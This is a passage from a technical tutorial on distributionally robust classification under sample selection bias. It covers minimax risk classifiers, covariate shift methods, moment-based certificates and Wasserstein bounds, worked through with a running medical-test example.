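For $Q_B$, knowing the share of positive tests does not help, because the adversary's worst populations already had the correct share. Adding the class total (63.6% ill) changes the minimax rule to calling everyone ill. That rule misclassifies all the healthy people and no one else, so its error is 36.4% in every permitted population. It is also the best rule under $Q_B$, and differs from both the ERM rule and the earlier minimax rule.

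Using a class total instead to make the classifier label the right number of people as ill can increase its error. Under $Q_B$, a rule that labels everyone with a positive test as ill, plus enough randomly chosen others to reach 63.6%, has an error of 39.5%.

Outside facts can also show that the radii are wrong. Suppose the true population is $Q_B$, but the analyst still believes that $|\rho|\le0.25$. With 30% positive tests, ill people with a positive test make up at most 30% of the population, and the radii allow at most 17.5% for ill people with a negative test. Together these make at most 47.5%, but the class total for ill people is 63.6%. The set is therefore empty, and at least one assumption is wrong. The share of positive tests alone would not have revealed this. An analyst who automatically widens the radii until the set is non-empty would miss the warning.

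### Moving the centre

The analyst can also use the 34% to reweight the sample, so that the centre has the right share of positive tests. For $Q_A$, the largest error in any cell then falls from 0.084 to 0.050. If one common radius has to cover all four cells, the worst-case risk of "predict $x$" falls from 30.8% to 24.4%, provided the analyst also keeps the exact constraint. But the share of healthy people with a negative test, which was exactly right before the reweighting, is off by 0.050 afterwards, so the old radii no longer apply. For $Q_B$, the largest error falls only from 0.280 to 0.263.

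With many inputs, unlabelled records from the population can supply the weights. Awad and Atia (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation*, reweight $n$ labelled cases to resemble $t$ unlabelled target cases and put an MMD ball around the result. If no weight exceeds $B$ and the kernel never exceeds 1, they set the radius to

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{n}+\frac1t}+\sqrt{\frac1t}\right)\left(1+\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta}\right).$$

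With 10,000 labelled cases, 1,000 unlabelled ones, $B=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.31. Unlimited labelled cases would reduce it only to 0.22, so collecting more unlabelled records can be worthwhile. The radius accounts only for sampling error, so the coverage claim depends on the covariate shift assumption.

### The robust bias-aware classifier

Reweighting extrapolates from common inputs to rare ones, and it assigns large weights where the sample has few examples. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) instead starts from the view that a classifier should be unsure where it has seen little data. The paper assumes covariate shift and treats the input distributions $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ as known, or well estimated from unlabelled data.

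The adversary in their game chooses only the label probabilities $g(y\mid x)$. These must reproduce the moments of the training distribution, but the loss counts on target inputs:

$$\min_h\ \max_g\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\Big[-\sum_y g(y\mid x)\log h(y\mid x)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{x\sim P}\Big[\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,\Phi(x,y)\Big]=\tau.$$

As with the logarithmic loss earlier, the solution is the most uncertain set of label probabilities that the constraints allow. Here the uncertainty is an average over $Q$, while the constraints are averages over $P$. A confident prediction at an input $x$ reduces the average entropy in proportion to $Q(x)$ and helps to match the moments in proportion to $P(x)$. Confident predictions therefore help to match the moments with the least loss of entropy where $P(x)/Q(x)$ is large.

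The algebra confirms this. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the moment constraints, setting the derivative with respect to $h(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

$$-Q(x)\big(\log h(y\mid x)+1\big)+P(x)\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)=\text{a constant for each }x,$$

and therefore

$$h(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)\Big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y')\Big)}.$$

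This classifier is logistic regression with every score multiplied by the ratio of the training density to the target density. Suppose the unscaled scores of two labels differ by 2. The favoured label gets a probability of 88% at an input that is equally common in both distributions, 98% at one that is twice as common in training, and 62% at one that is four times as common in the target population. Importance weighting breaks down when the sample lacks some kinds of input, but this classifier gives each label a probability of 50% at inputs that never occur in the training distribution.

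Training looks impossible at first, because the objective is the log-likelihood of target labels that nobody has. But the scores contain the factor $P(x)/Q(x)$, and when we differentiate an average over $Q$, the two $Q(x)$ terms cancel. The gradient is

$$\tau-\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\Big[\sum_y h(y\mid x)\,\Phi(x,y)\Big],$$

which needs only the training sample. Each step computes the classifier's probabilities on the training cases, compares the resulting moments with those of the actual labels, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the difference. The problem is convex, so this converges to the best solution. Allowing the moments a small tolerance adds an L1 or L2 penalty on $\theta$. The tolerance only has to cover sampling error, because the constraints describe $P$.

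In this method, the features are all that stops the classifier from being uncertain everywhere, whereas in logistic regression they determine how it extrapolates. If there are too few, the classifier can match the moments by being confident where target cases are rare. In a simulated example, Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, found that adding second- and third-order features to first-order ones reduced average uncertainty on target cases from 0.93 to 0.73, where 1 is a coin flip. They use kernels to impose many moment constraints without listing the features.

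The method does not protect against selection related to the label. In the running example, the four cell moments fix the probability of illness at 90% after a positive test and 16.7% after a negative one, for any density ratio. The true probabilities in $Q_A$ are 81% and 24%.

### Importance weighting as a special case

Liu and Ziebart also allow an expert to supply different constraints. Suppose the expert asserts that the reweighted sample moments are the moments of the target population:

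$$\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\Big[\sum_y g(y\mid x)\,\Phi(x,y)\Big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}\,\Phi(x_i,y_i).$$

Now the constraints and the loss are both averages over $Q$. The density ratio disappears from the scores, and the solution is ordinary logistic regression trained with importance weights.

Under covariate shift with full overlap, the two sides of this equation are equal on average over repeated samples, but the assumption treats the estimate from one finite sample as exact, even when a handful of heavily weighted cases produced it. Liu and Ziebart describe this as a particularly strong assumption. An expert can also make an intermediate assumption by specifying a distribution of inputs, wider than the sample but narrower than the target, over which the sample's moments should still hold. The classifier is then more confident within that region and cautious beyond it.

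### Weighting both training and target cases

Importance weights become extreme where $Q(x)/P(x)$ is large. The robust bias-aware classifier has the mirror-image problem, because its scores become extreme where $P(x)/Q(x)$ is large, and it can then be very confident about a few target cases and vague about the rest. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, split the correction between the two sides. They give training cases a weight $\beta(x)$ and the features of target cases a weight $\alpha(x)$:

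$$\beta(x)=\min\Big\{\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},\,C\Big\},\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\Big\{C\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\,1\Big\}.$$

If $Q(x)/P(x)$ is below the cap $C$, then $\alpha=1$ and this is plain importance weighting. Above the cap, $\beta$ stops at $C$ and $\alpha$ falls below 1 to compensate. In both cases $\alpha(x)Q(x)=\beta(x)P(x)$, so under covariate shift

$$\mathbb E_Q[\alpha(x)\Phi(x,y)]=\mathbb E_P[\beta(x)\Phi(x,y)].$$

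Simply cutting off large importance weights would bias the moments. Here the capped average is an unbiased estimate of a slightly different moment, and the ambiguity set constrains that one:

$$\mathcal U=\big\{D:\ |\mathbb E_D[\alpha(x)\Phi(x,y)]-\tau|\le\lambda,\ \ D_x=Q_x\big\},\qquad \tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta(x_i)\Phi(x_i,y_i).$$

An input that is 50 times as common in the target population as in training would have a plain importance weight of 50. With $C=5$, its training weight is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If 50 is the largest ratio anywhere and the features lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of a moment estimated from 10,000 training cases at 1.36 with plain importance weights (at 95% confidence), which is too loose to be useful for a feature with that range. With the cap, the bound is 0.136. Without it, the analyst would need a hundred times as many training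 cases to get the same bound.

The drawback is that the constraint is weaker at inputs where $\alpha$ is small, so the adversary has more freedom there and the classifier's probabilities move towards an even split. Multiplying all the scores at an input by $\alpha$ doesn't change which label scores highest, so the deterministic version can classify new cases without computing weights. Setting $\beta=1$ everywhere and $\alpha=P(x)/Q(x)$ gives the robust bias-aware constraints, so both older methods are special cases.

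The set fixes the inputs to those of the target population, which extends the 34% constraint from the running example to every input. As with other sets that fix the inputs, training minimizes an average, so standard stochastic gradient methods work.

$P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are unknown in practice, so Segovia-Martín and colleagues estimate the weights from unlabelled target cases. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together so that the two weighted samples have similar kernel averages, while keeping $\beta$ below a cap and $\alpha$ not too far from 1. They try several caps and keep the one with the lowest minimax risk, and they set $\lambda$ to the smallest radii that leave the set non-empty. These radii are convenient for training but may be much too small for coverage. The MRCpy library implements the method.

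### Projecting the sample onto known averages

When the only outside information is a few averages, there are no target inputs to fix and no density ratio to compute. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, look for the distribution that changes the training distribution as little as possible while agreeing with the known facts. If $\psi$ is the list of functions with known averages and $E$ the set of values those averages may take, the projection is

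$$P^*=\arg\min_D\ \mathbb E_D\Big[\log\frac{D}{P}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_D[\psi(x,y)]\in E.$$

The projection minimizes the relative entropy of $D$ with respect to $P$. In the paper's example, elderly men are over-represented in a heart disease study, but the analyst knows that the population's mean age is between 40 and 45. If the mean age in the sample is 55, the projection has a mean age of 45, the nearest permitted value. On a finite sample, the projection gives case $j$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-z\cdot\psi(x_j,y_j))$, and a fast gradient method finds $z$.

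To allow for sampling error, the second step trains the classifier against every distribution that agrees with the facts and lies within relative entropy $r$ of the projection. The probability that the risk under $P^*$ exceeds the reported worst-case risk then falls roughly as $e^{-rn}$.

This guarantee is about $P^*$, so it applies to $Q$ only if $Q$ is the projection. Sutter and colleagues justify that assumption with a theorem about random samples. If a large random sample from $P$ happened to have averages in $E$, its cases would look like draws from $P^*$. But people who avoid hospitals are not missing by chance, and there is no reason to expect selection to make the smallest change that fits the known averages.

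In the running example, projecting onto the 34% of positive tests gives the same weights as importance weighting, and the same 14.4% estimate of the error of "predict $x$" under $Q_A$. With four cells and 10,000 cases, their finite-sample bound requires a radius $r$ of about 0.004 at 95% confidence, which is too small to include $Q_A$, at 0.021 from the projection. An analyst could choose a larger $r$ to cover the remaining selection bias, but would have to justify it like any other radius.

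Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, work out when such weights are good enough to estimate an average outcome in the target population. Under covariate shift, matching the known averages exactly gives the right answer in large samples if either the expected outcome given the inputs or the logarithm of $Q(x)/P(x)$ is linear in the matched functions. Suppose a study over-represents both the very young and the very old. Its mean age may already be correct, in which case matching the mean changes nothing, and the estimate will be wrong if illness depends nonlinearly on age. An analyst who can ask a statistics office for only a few numbers should therefore ask for the spread of ages, or the share in each age group, as well as the mean. Sheng and colleagues also let the analyst specify another form for the density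 ratio and test whether it fits, and their standard errors account for the published averages being estimates too.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use similar facts to check a finished classifier. Census microdata and registries often give the joint distribution of a few variables, such as income and education, but only means and variances for others, such as disability. Liu et al. first weight the sample to match the population's mix of income and education. Within each income and education group, they then assume that every combination of inputs and outcome is as common in the population as in the disability group where it is most common. The resulting weighted average loss is an upper bound on the population loss if selection depends only on variables that the sample records, and not on the outcome. In the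 running example, selection does depend on the outcome.

### Class totals when selection depends on the label

The label's average can be one of the known averages in a projection. If the analyst knows both the share of positive tests and the share of ill people, the projection estimates the error of "predict $x$" at 15.5% for $Q_A$ and 35.0% for $Q_B$, against true errors of 22.4% and 42.4%. For $Q_B$ this is much closer to the truth than the 14.7% from weighting by test result, but it is still just below the estimated error of calling everyone ill, which is actually the better rule. The box set with the same two facts gave the correct ranking, partly because of the analyst's radii.

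Guan, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation*, spell out what one has to believe for this kind of correction to work. They combine a biased online survey with reliable totals, and allow people's chance of responding to depend on the outcome. Among people with the same inputs, the population's label probabilities are proportional to

$$P(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\eta(x,y)\big),$$

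where the analyst chooses the function $\eta$ and the known totals help to determine $\theta$. If several values of $\theta$ fit, they take the one that stays closest to the survey. If $\eta$ is simply 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy ones, the survey misstates the odds of illness by the same factor at every input.

In the running example, this choice of $\eta$ gives exactly the projection above. It falls short because the sample over-represents the ill among people who test positive and under-represents them among people who test negative, and a single factor can't correct errors in opposite directions. Separate totals for the two test results would solve the problem, and together with the share of positive tests they would determine all four cells.

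The choice of $\eta$ matters most when the totals cover only part of the population. If the analyst knows the average outcome only for the eastern United States, a plain projection corrects the eastern responses and leaves the others unchanged. Guan and colleagues' model extends the correction to the other states if the analyst assumes that the same distrust of surveys affects responses everywhere. In their tests, it cut the average error of state-level estimates of Medicaid enrolment by 77% compared with the survey alone. The model requires the full input distribution of the population, and its optimization problem is not convex, so finding the best $\theta$ takes more care.

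### Combining several partial sources

An analyst may have a skewed labelled sample, a registry and a second hospital's data, each with its own faults. Şen and colleagues argue for giving each source its own ambiguity set and intersecting the sets, which they call fusion, instead of pooling the data or averaging the distributions. An uninformative source does no harm in an intersection because its set is large and excludes little, whereas averaging lets a poor source dilute a good one.

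For box sets with the same features, the analyst again keeps the narrowest range for each moment, and training remains a linear program. Sets based on transport distances are much harder to combine. Known exact methods involve every combination of one record from each source, so three sources with 1,000 records each produce a billion combinations. For some of these sets, even deciding whether the intersection is empty is NP-hard.

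Şen and colleagues avoid this problem with an approximation. They compute a separate worst case for each source and link them through adjustment functions. These functions could take any form in the exact problem, but the approximation allows only a linear function plus a constant, which makes the problem manageable. The result never underestimates the worst-case risk, so it is still a valid upper limit if the target distribution belongs to every source's set.

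Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine several labelled sources with a few unlabelled target cases. They estimate the label probabilities separately in each source, and the adversary may choose any mixture of these estimates close to a reference mixture. The adversary may also move each target input by a limited distance, which guards against relying too heavily on the few target cases. With only one source, the analyst can split it by a natural grouping or draw random subsamples, and treat the resulting groups as separate sources.

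The adversary can only choose mixtures of the source distributions. If the probability of illness after a negative test is between 10% and 25% in every hospital, it is also in that range in every mixture, so the adversary cannot choose $Q_B$, where it is 54%.

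## Reading the worst-case risk as a guarantee

Training returns a classifier and its worst-case risk. If the target distribution $Q$ is in the ambiguity set, the classifier's error under $Q$ is at most this risk, which therefore serves as a certificate. An analyst can compute such a certificate for any classifier, including a neural network or a rule a doctor wrote.

The bound for ERM in the first section grew with the number of candidate rules, since each extra candidate is another chance for a misleadingly low training error. The guarantee here requires only accurate moment estimates, which don't depend on the classifier. If every true moment is within its radius, the certificates of all classifiers hold at once. An analyst can therefore certify a thousand classifiers and keep the one with the lowest bound, without correcting for the search.

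Bondugula and colleagues require the set to contain "the underlying distribution of the training samples", which is enough when the sample represents the target population. With a skewed sample, the worst-case risk over a set that contains $P$ but not $Q$ bounds only the error under $P$. As Segovia-Martín and colleagues point out, the method doesn't need the two distributions to match. However, the set has to contain $Q$.

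### The upper and lower bounds

Mazuelas and colleagues give two convex programs, one for the largest risk that a rule $h$ can have over the set and one for the smallest:

$$\overline R(h)=\min_{\mu}\ 1-\tau\cdot\mu+\max_{x,y}\big[\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-h(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\cdot|\mu|,$$
$$\underline R(h)=\max_{\mu}\ 1-\tau\cdot\mu+\min_{x,y}\big[\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)-h(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\cdot|\mu|.$$

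The upper program is the first step of the training derivation, with $h$ held fixed. The lower program reverses the inequalities. For any weights $\mu$, the loss $1-h(y\mid x)$ on each case is at least $1-\mu\cdot\Phi(x,y)$ plus the minimum in the formula. When we average this bound over a distribution in the set, replacing the distribution's moments by $\tau$ changes the result by at most $\lambda\cdot|\mu|$.

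For an MRC, training already gives the upper bound, so only the lower bound needs a separate calculation. The linear program for each bound has one constraint for every combination of input and label. With 70,000 images and ten classes, that is 700,000 constraints, compared with about 72 million for training.

In the running example, with the radii that follow from $|\rho|\le0.25$ (using the standard deviations from $Q_A$), the upper bound on the risk of "predict $x$" was 26.5%. The rule is wrong only about healthy people with a positive test and ill people with a negative test. The first group's share of the population can be zero, but the second group's can't fall below 2.5%, so the lower bound on the risk is 2.5%.

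The lower bound also helps when comparing a cautious rule with a bolder one. With the separate radii that just cover $Q_B$, the rule that flips a coin after a negative test has an upper bound on error of 39.4%, three points below that of "predict $x$". But the coin-flipping rule's error is at least 28.6% in every permitted population, while the error of "predict $x$" could be as low as 3.6%.

### When the set misses the target

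Suppose that some radii are too small and $Q$ is outside the set. The weights $\mu^*$ from training still satisfy $1-h(y\mid x)\le1-\mu^*\cdot\Phi(x,y)+\varphi(\mu^*)$ for every case. Averaging this over $Q$ gives

$$\text{risk}_Q(h)\ \le\ 1-\mu^*\cdot\mathbb E_Q[\Phi]+\varphi(\mu^*).$$

The certificate is $\overline R=1-\tau\cdot\mu^*+\varphi(\mu^*)+\lambda\cdot|\mu^*|$, so

$$\text{risk}_Q(h)\ \le\ \overline R+(\tau-\mathbb E_Q[\Phi])\cdot\mu^*-\lambda\cdot|\mu^*|\ \le\ \overline R+\big(|\mathbb E_Q[\Phi]-\tau|-\lambda\big)\cdot|\mu^*|.$$

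Mazuelas and colleagues state the result as the last expression. Each moment adds the amount by which its error exceeds its radius, multiplied by the size of its weight. A moment with zero weight therefore adds nothing, however large its error, and one with a needlessly large radius can offset another moment's excess error. The middle expression also accounts for the direction of each error. If $Q$ has even fewer misclassified people than the radii allow, $Q$ is outside the set but the certificate still holds.

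Mazuelas and colleagues conclude that the reported risk remains a fair approximation as long as the radii are not much too small. This is reassuring about sampling noise, which produces many errors slightly larger than the radii, but selection can produce one far larger error on a heavily weighted moment. The derivation also assumes that the inequality holds at every input found in $Q$, so unfamiliar kinds of input can break the bound even if all the moments are right.

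### The same certificate in cases A and B

With the radii based on $\rho$, training selects the rule "predict $x$". The weights are $-1$ on the two cells where the rule is wrong and 0 on the two where it is right. The table shows how far each moment's error exceeds its radius. A negative number means the error is smaller than the radius.

| Cell | Weight | Radius | Excess if $Q=Q_A$ | Excess if $Q=Q_B$ |
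|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=1$ | 0 | 0.091 | −0.007 | 0.013 |
| $x=1,\ y=0$ | −1 | 0.050 | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| $x=0,\ y=1$ | −1 | 0.075 | −0.015 | 0.205 |
| $x=0,\ y=0$ | 0 | 0.102 | −0.102 | 0.078 |
| Certificate | | | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Corrected bound | | | 22.4% | 42.4% |

In this example the corrected bound equals the true error in both cases. The certificate holds in case A, where it is 4.1 points above the true error, but fails in case B, where it is 15.9 points below. Three radii are too small in case B, but two of them belong to cells with zero weight, so the failure comes entirely from the third cell, ill people with a negative test.

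These figures ignore sampling error. With 100,000 cases, allowing an extra 0.010 per cell for it raises the certificate to 28.5%. If the radii cover the selection bias, the error under $Q$ is then at most 28.5% with at least 95% probability. The 95% accounts only for random variation in the sample, not for the possibility that the analyst is wrong about $\rho$.

No test on the training sample can distinguish case B from case A, because the sample comes from $P$ in both cases. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in case A also raises an alarm 5% of the time in case B, whatever the sample size.

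Certificates have the same limitation. If a formula applied to the sample gives at least 42.4% with 95% probability in case B, it also does so in case A, where the true error is only 22.4%. Citing Sutter and colleagues, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information about the shift. As the previous section showed, outside statistics can reveal that the limit on $\rho$ is wrong.

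### Errors within subgroups

The certificate bounds the average error over the population, and the error in a particular group can be much higher. In case A, where the 26.5% is a valid bound, "predict $x$" misclassifies 36.7% of ill people and 11.3% of healthy people. A classifier could even misclassify everyone in a group that makes up a quarter of the population without violating the certificate.

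The ambiguity set can also bound the error in a group the analyst chooses. To check whether the error among ill people can exceed some level $c$, the analyst replaces the loss with the loss minus $c$ for ill people and with 0 for everyone else, then maximizes the expectation over the set. If the maximum is not positive, no population in the set has an error above $c$ among ill people. In the example, the smallest $c$ for which this holds is 39.4%.

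The worst-served group is often one that nobody would think to name. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors vary significantly across combinations of age and race, in ways that don't appear when you look at either alone.

In their method, the analyst chooses a list of attributes and a minimum group size. The method fits a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, averages the predicted losses over the worst-off group of that size, and corrects for errors in the second model. For warfarin they suggest a minimum of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group aged 50 or over. The analyst can also set an acceptable loss and look for the smallest group size at which the worst-case average loss stays within it.

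However, these groups are parts of the population that produced the data. With the test result as the only attribute, the method would estimate an error of 16.7% among people with a negative test, which is correct under $P$, but the error in this group under $Q_A$ is 24.2%.

### Features chosen from the same data

If the features were chosen by a search on the same sample, their sample averages may be unusually far from the true moments, so the certificate can fail even when the sample isn't skewed.

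If the features came from a finite list, the analyst can correct for the search by counting every feature considered, not only those kept. With two labels and 95% confidence, counting all 1,000 candidate thresholds instead of only the two kept makes the sampling radius about 1.5 times as large. It is harder to correct for features that are outputs of a neural network trained on the same sample, because training could have produced so many different networks. It is simpler to train the network on one part of the sample and estimate the moments on another.

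Searching over features doesn't change the allowance for selection bias, because that allowance isn't computed from the sample. But the analyst's limit on $\rho$ must hold for whichever features the search selects.

### Certificates for a different loss

Many robust methods certify a bound on a surrogate loss, such as the logarithmic loss, which isn't automatically a bound on the error rate. With two classes, a rule that always gives the true label a probability of 49% has a logarithmic loss of 0.71, yet it picks the wrong label every time. Dividing the logarithmic loss by $\log 2\approx0.693$ gives an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so a certified loss of 0.30 guarantees only that the error is at most about 43%. The support vector machine's loss, $\max\{0,1-z\}$, is never below the 0-1 loss, so it needs no conversion.

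Bounding the error separately is usually better than converting the worst-case loss into an error bound. In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) train a classifier against the worst-case logarithmic loss, then solve two linear programs to find the trained classifier's largest and smallest error. With 1,000 cases, training took 9.2 seconds and the linear programs took 0.05 seconds.

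### Vacuous certificates and wide gaps

With two classes, a certificate of 50% is useless, because a coin flip has that error in every population. With $k$ classes, guessing uniformly at random has an error of $1-1/k$. If the analyst knows the share of each class, the benchmark is the error of always predicting the most common class, and a more elaborate classifier should have a lower certificate than that.

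A theorem's correction terms can also make a certificate vacuous. When the solver checks only a random sample of the possible inputs, the theorem from Mazuelas and colleagues adds a term to the bound. With two labels, four moments and 10,000 inputs, that term exceeds 1. In their experiments on two large datasets, the actual effect of sampling disappeared quickly as the number of inputs grew. So for continuous features, an analyst who quotes the bound without the added term is relying more on experience than on the theorem. The running example avoids this problem because it has only two possible inputs.

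If the upper and lower bounds are far apart, solving both programs again with every radius set to zero shows why. Any gap that remains comes from moments that don't determine the classifier's loss, and the analyst needs different features. If the gap closes, the radii caused it, and better limits or outside statistics would help. For "predict $x$", both bounds become 14% with the four cell moments but stay at 0% and 100% with only the label shares.

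The penalties $\lambda_i|\mu_i^*|$ show how much each radius adds to the certificate of 26.5%. That total consists of the 14% error at the centre, 5.0 points for uncertainty about healthy people with a positive test, and 7.5 points for uncertainty about ill people with a negative test. Halving the radius for this last group would lower the certificate by 3.7 points, but doing the same for ill people with a positive test would not change it.

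A narrow gap between the bounds means that the analyst knows the error precisely, but the error can still be high. For example, once the share of ill people is known to be 63.6%, the lower and upper bounds on the error of calling everyone ill are both 36.4%.

### How tight the bounds are on real data

Mazuelas and colleagues (2020) compared the bounds with measured errors on six standard datasets. They used up to about 200 features, each combining a label with a threshold on a single variable. They computed the bounds once from all the data and estimated the error by tenfold cross-validation.

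| Dataset | Lower bound | Measured error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammographic | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| Haberman | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| Indian liver | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| Diabetes | 22% | 26% | 28% |
| Credit | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Glass | 22% | 36% | 47% |

Every measured error is within its bounds, and only the Glass bounds are too wide to be of much use. But the radii were $0.25/\sqrt n$, while the paper's theorem requires about $2.1/\sqrt n$ for 95% confidence with this many features. The thresholds also came from the training data, which the theorem does not allow for. The bounds are therefore good estimates of the error, but they are not guaranteed at the 95% level.

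The 2022 paper by Mazuelas and colleagues makes a larger comparison, using ten datasets, twenty random splits of each with a fifth of the cases held out, and twenty settings of the feature mapping. The difference between the bound and the test error was around 5 percentage points for MRCs and around 10 for their deterministic versions. The MRC bounds were much tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds, an older kind of guarantee, computed for support vector machines. They were also more reliable than bounds from robust logistic regression with one fixed Wasserstein radius, a setting that needed tuning for each dataset.

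The radii were small here too. But the test on two large datasets described earlier also included bounds computed with radii valid at 95% confidence, and these bounds were still informative.

The same comparison tested whether the bound can replace cross-validation for choosing a setting. For each split, the authors kept the feature mapping with the lowest bound. The deterministic MRC's test error was then within one percentage point of a cross-validated support vector machine's on all ten datasets, and each candidate setting needed one training run instead of ten. This could be valuable with a skewed sample, where cross-validation measures the wrong error, provided the radii account for the sample selection. The bound cannot be used to choose the radius, because a smaller radius never gives a higher bound.

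All these experiments split the data at random, so the training and test cases came from the same distribution and only sampling error could put the target outside the set. A typical gap of 5 points is evidence that the features described the loss well, but it doesn't measure how often an analyst's limit on selection bias is correct.

### Comparison with Wasserstein bounds

The 2022 paper's comparison with methods based on the Wasserstein distance is now out of date. The paper reports a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ for those methods, where $d$ is the number of input variables, while its own sampling allowance shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

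A Wasserstein ball, one of the transport-based sets mentioned earlier, is centred on the sample. The classical approach makes the ball large enough to contain $P$. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restates the result that the required radius shrinks as $n^{-1/\max\{d,2\}}$ in large samples. Halving the radius takes four times as many cases with two variables and 1,024 times as many with ten.

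*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proved that, for a broad class of smooth losses, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough to make the worst-case loss an upper bound on the true expected loss, with no error term. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extended this result to continuous losses that need not be smooth, including those of support vector machines and common neural networks.

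They achieve this by requiring only that, for every loss function in a given family, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least the true expected loss. The ball no longer has to contain $P$. The guarantee therefore depends on the family of classifiers, as in ERM, and for models with $p$ parameters the constants grow with $\sqrt p$. The moment-based bound does not depend on the family. The losses must also be continuous, which excludes the 0-1 loss, so an analyst who wants to bound the error rate must again use a surrogate loss.

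The constants in Le and Malick's theorem are also large. If every problem-specific quantity in the theorem equalled 1, the guarantee at 95% confidence would apply only to samples of more than about 2.6 million cases. Le and Malick note that using the structure of a specific model could improve the constants.

The newer theory also covers skewed samples to some extent. Azizian and colleagues show that the bound holds for every target distribution whose squared distance from $P$ is at most $\rho_W(\rho_W-\rho_n)$, where $\rho_W$ is the radius of the ball and $\rho_n$ is a sampling allowance of order $1/\sqrt n$. With a radius of 0.5 and an allowance of 0.1, the bound covers shifts up to about 0.45. As with moments, the analyst needs outside information about how large the shift could be.

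If the radius exceeds a critical value, the adversary can move the whole population to the inputs and labels where some classifier's loss is greatest, and the bound for that classifier is then its maximum loss. A radius that allows only for sampling error eventually falls below this critical value as the sample grows, but one that allows for a large selection bias may not.

If the target lies outside the ball, Li, Mao and colleagues bound the resulting increase in risk by the distance from the ball to $Q$ times the fastest rate at which the loss can change. This term plays the same role as the correction for missed moments, but it grows with distance in every direction, including shifts that don't affect the classifier's errors.

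## When the result equals training on the full population

An analyst with a random labelled sample of the full population would train on it. Robust training on a skewed sample can match this by producing the same rule, a rule with the same risk under $Q$, or an equally low certificate. These do not always occur together. In case A, with the radii based on $|\rho|\le0.25$, robust training chooses "predict $x$", which is also the best rule for the full population, so both the rule and its 22.4% error match. But the certificate is 26.5%, and exact knowledge of the population's moments would lower it to 22.4%.

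"Training on the full population" can also mean two things. The analyst could run the same robust method with the exact moments of $Q$. Mazuelas and colleagues write $R_\Phi$ for the smallest worst-case risk over the set

$$\mathcal U_\infty=\big\{D:\ \mathbb E_D[\Phi(x,y)]=\mathbb E_Q[\Phi(x,y)]\big\}.$$

The Bayes risk is the risk of the best possible rule for $Q$. $R_\Phi$ is never below the Bayes risk, and the difference between them depends only on the features. The exact values of the four cell moments determine $Q$ completely, so with those moments both risks are 22.4% in case A and 36.4% in case B. With only the two label shares, $R_\Phi$ is 43.6% in case A, because the method would call everyone healthy even with unlimited random data. Mazuelas and colleagues prove that $R_\Phi$ approaches the Bayes risk as the analyst adds more random features from a kernel that distinguishes any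 two distributions.

### When selection leaves the moments unchanged

Suppose being sampled is uncorrelated with every component of $\Phi$ across the population. By Meng's identity, the moments of $P$ and $Q$ are then equal. As the sample grows and the radii shrink to zero, training on the skewed sample and training on the full population both solve

$$\min_\mu\ 1-\mathbb E_Q[\Phi]\cdot\mu+\varphi(\mu),$$

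so they have the same minimax rules and the same certificate, $R_\Phi$. (The two problems must also use the same list of possible inputs, since $\varphi$ depends on it.) An analyst who sets the radii for sampling noise alone is implicitly assuming that this condition holds.

$P$ and $Q$ can still differ. For example, a population with cells 0.30, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.44, in the usual order, has 46% ill people, just like the sample. An analyst who constrains only the label shares therefore gets the same result from either. But the resulting rule calls everyone healthy and has an error of 46%, while "predict $x$" would have an error of 26%. Matching full-population training is easy with few moments, but it may be worth little. The condition is much stronger when all four cells are constrained, because selection that is uncorrelated with every cell makes $P$ and $Q$ identical. Richer features bring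 $R_\Phi$ closer to the Bayes risk, but they also add moments that selection can distort.

### When one rule is best throughout the set

The moments don't have to agree for the rules to agree. Suppose some rule $h^*$ has the lowest risk under every distribution in the ambiguity set. For any other rule $h$ and any $D$ in the set,

$$\text{risk}_D(h^*)\ \le\ \text{risk}_D(h)\ \le\ \max_{D'\in\mathcal U}\text{risk}_{D'}(h).$$

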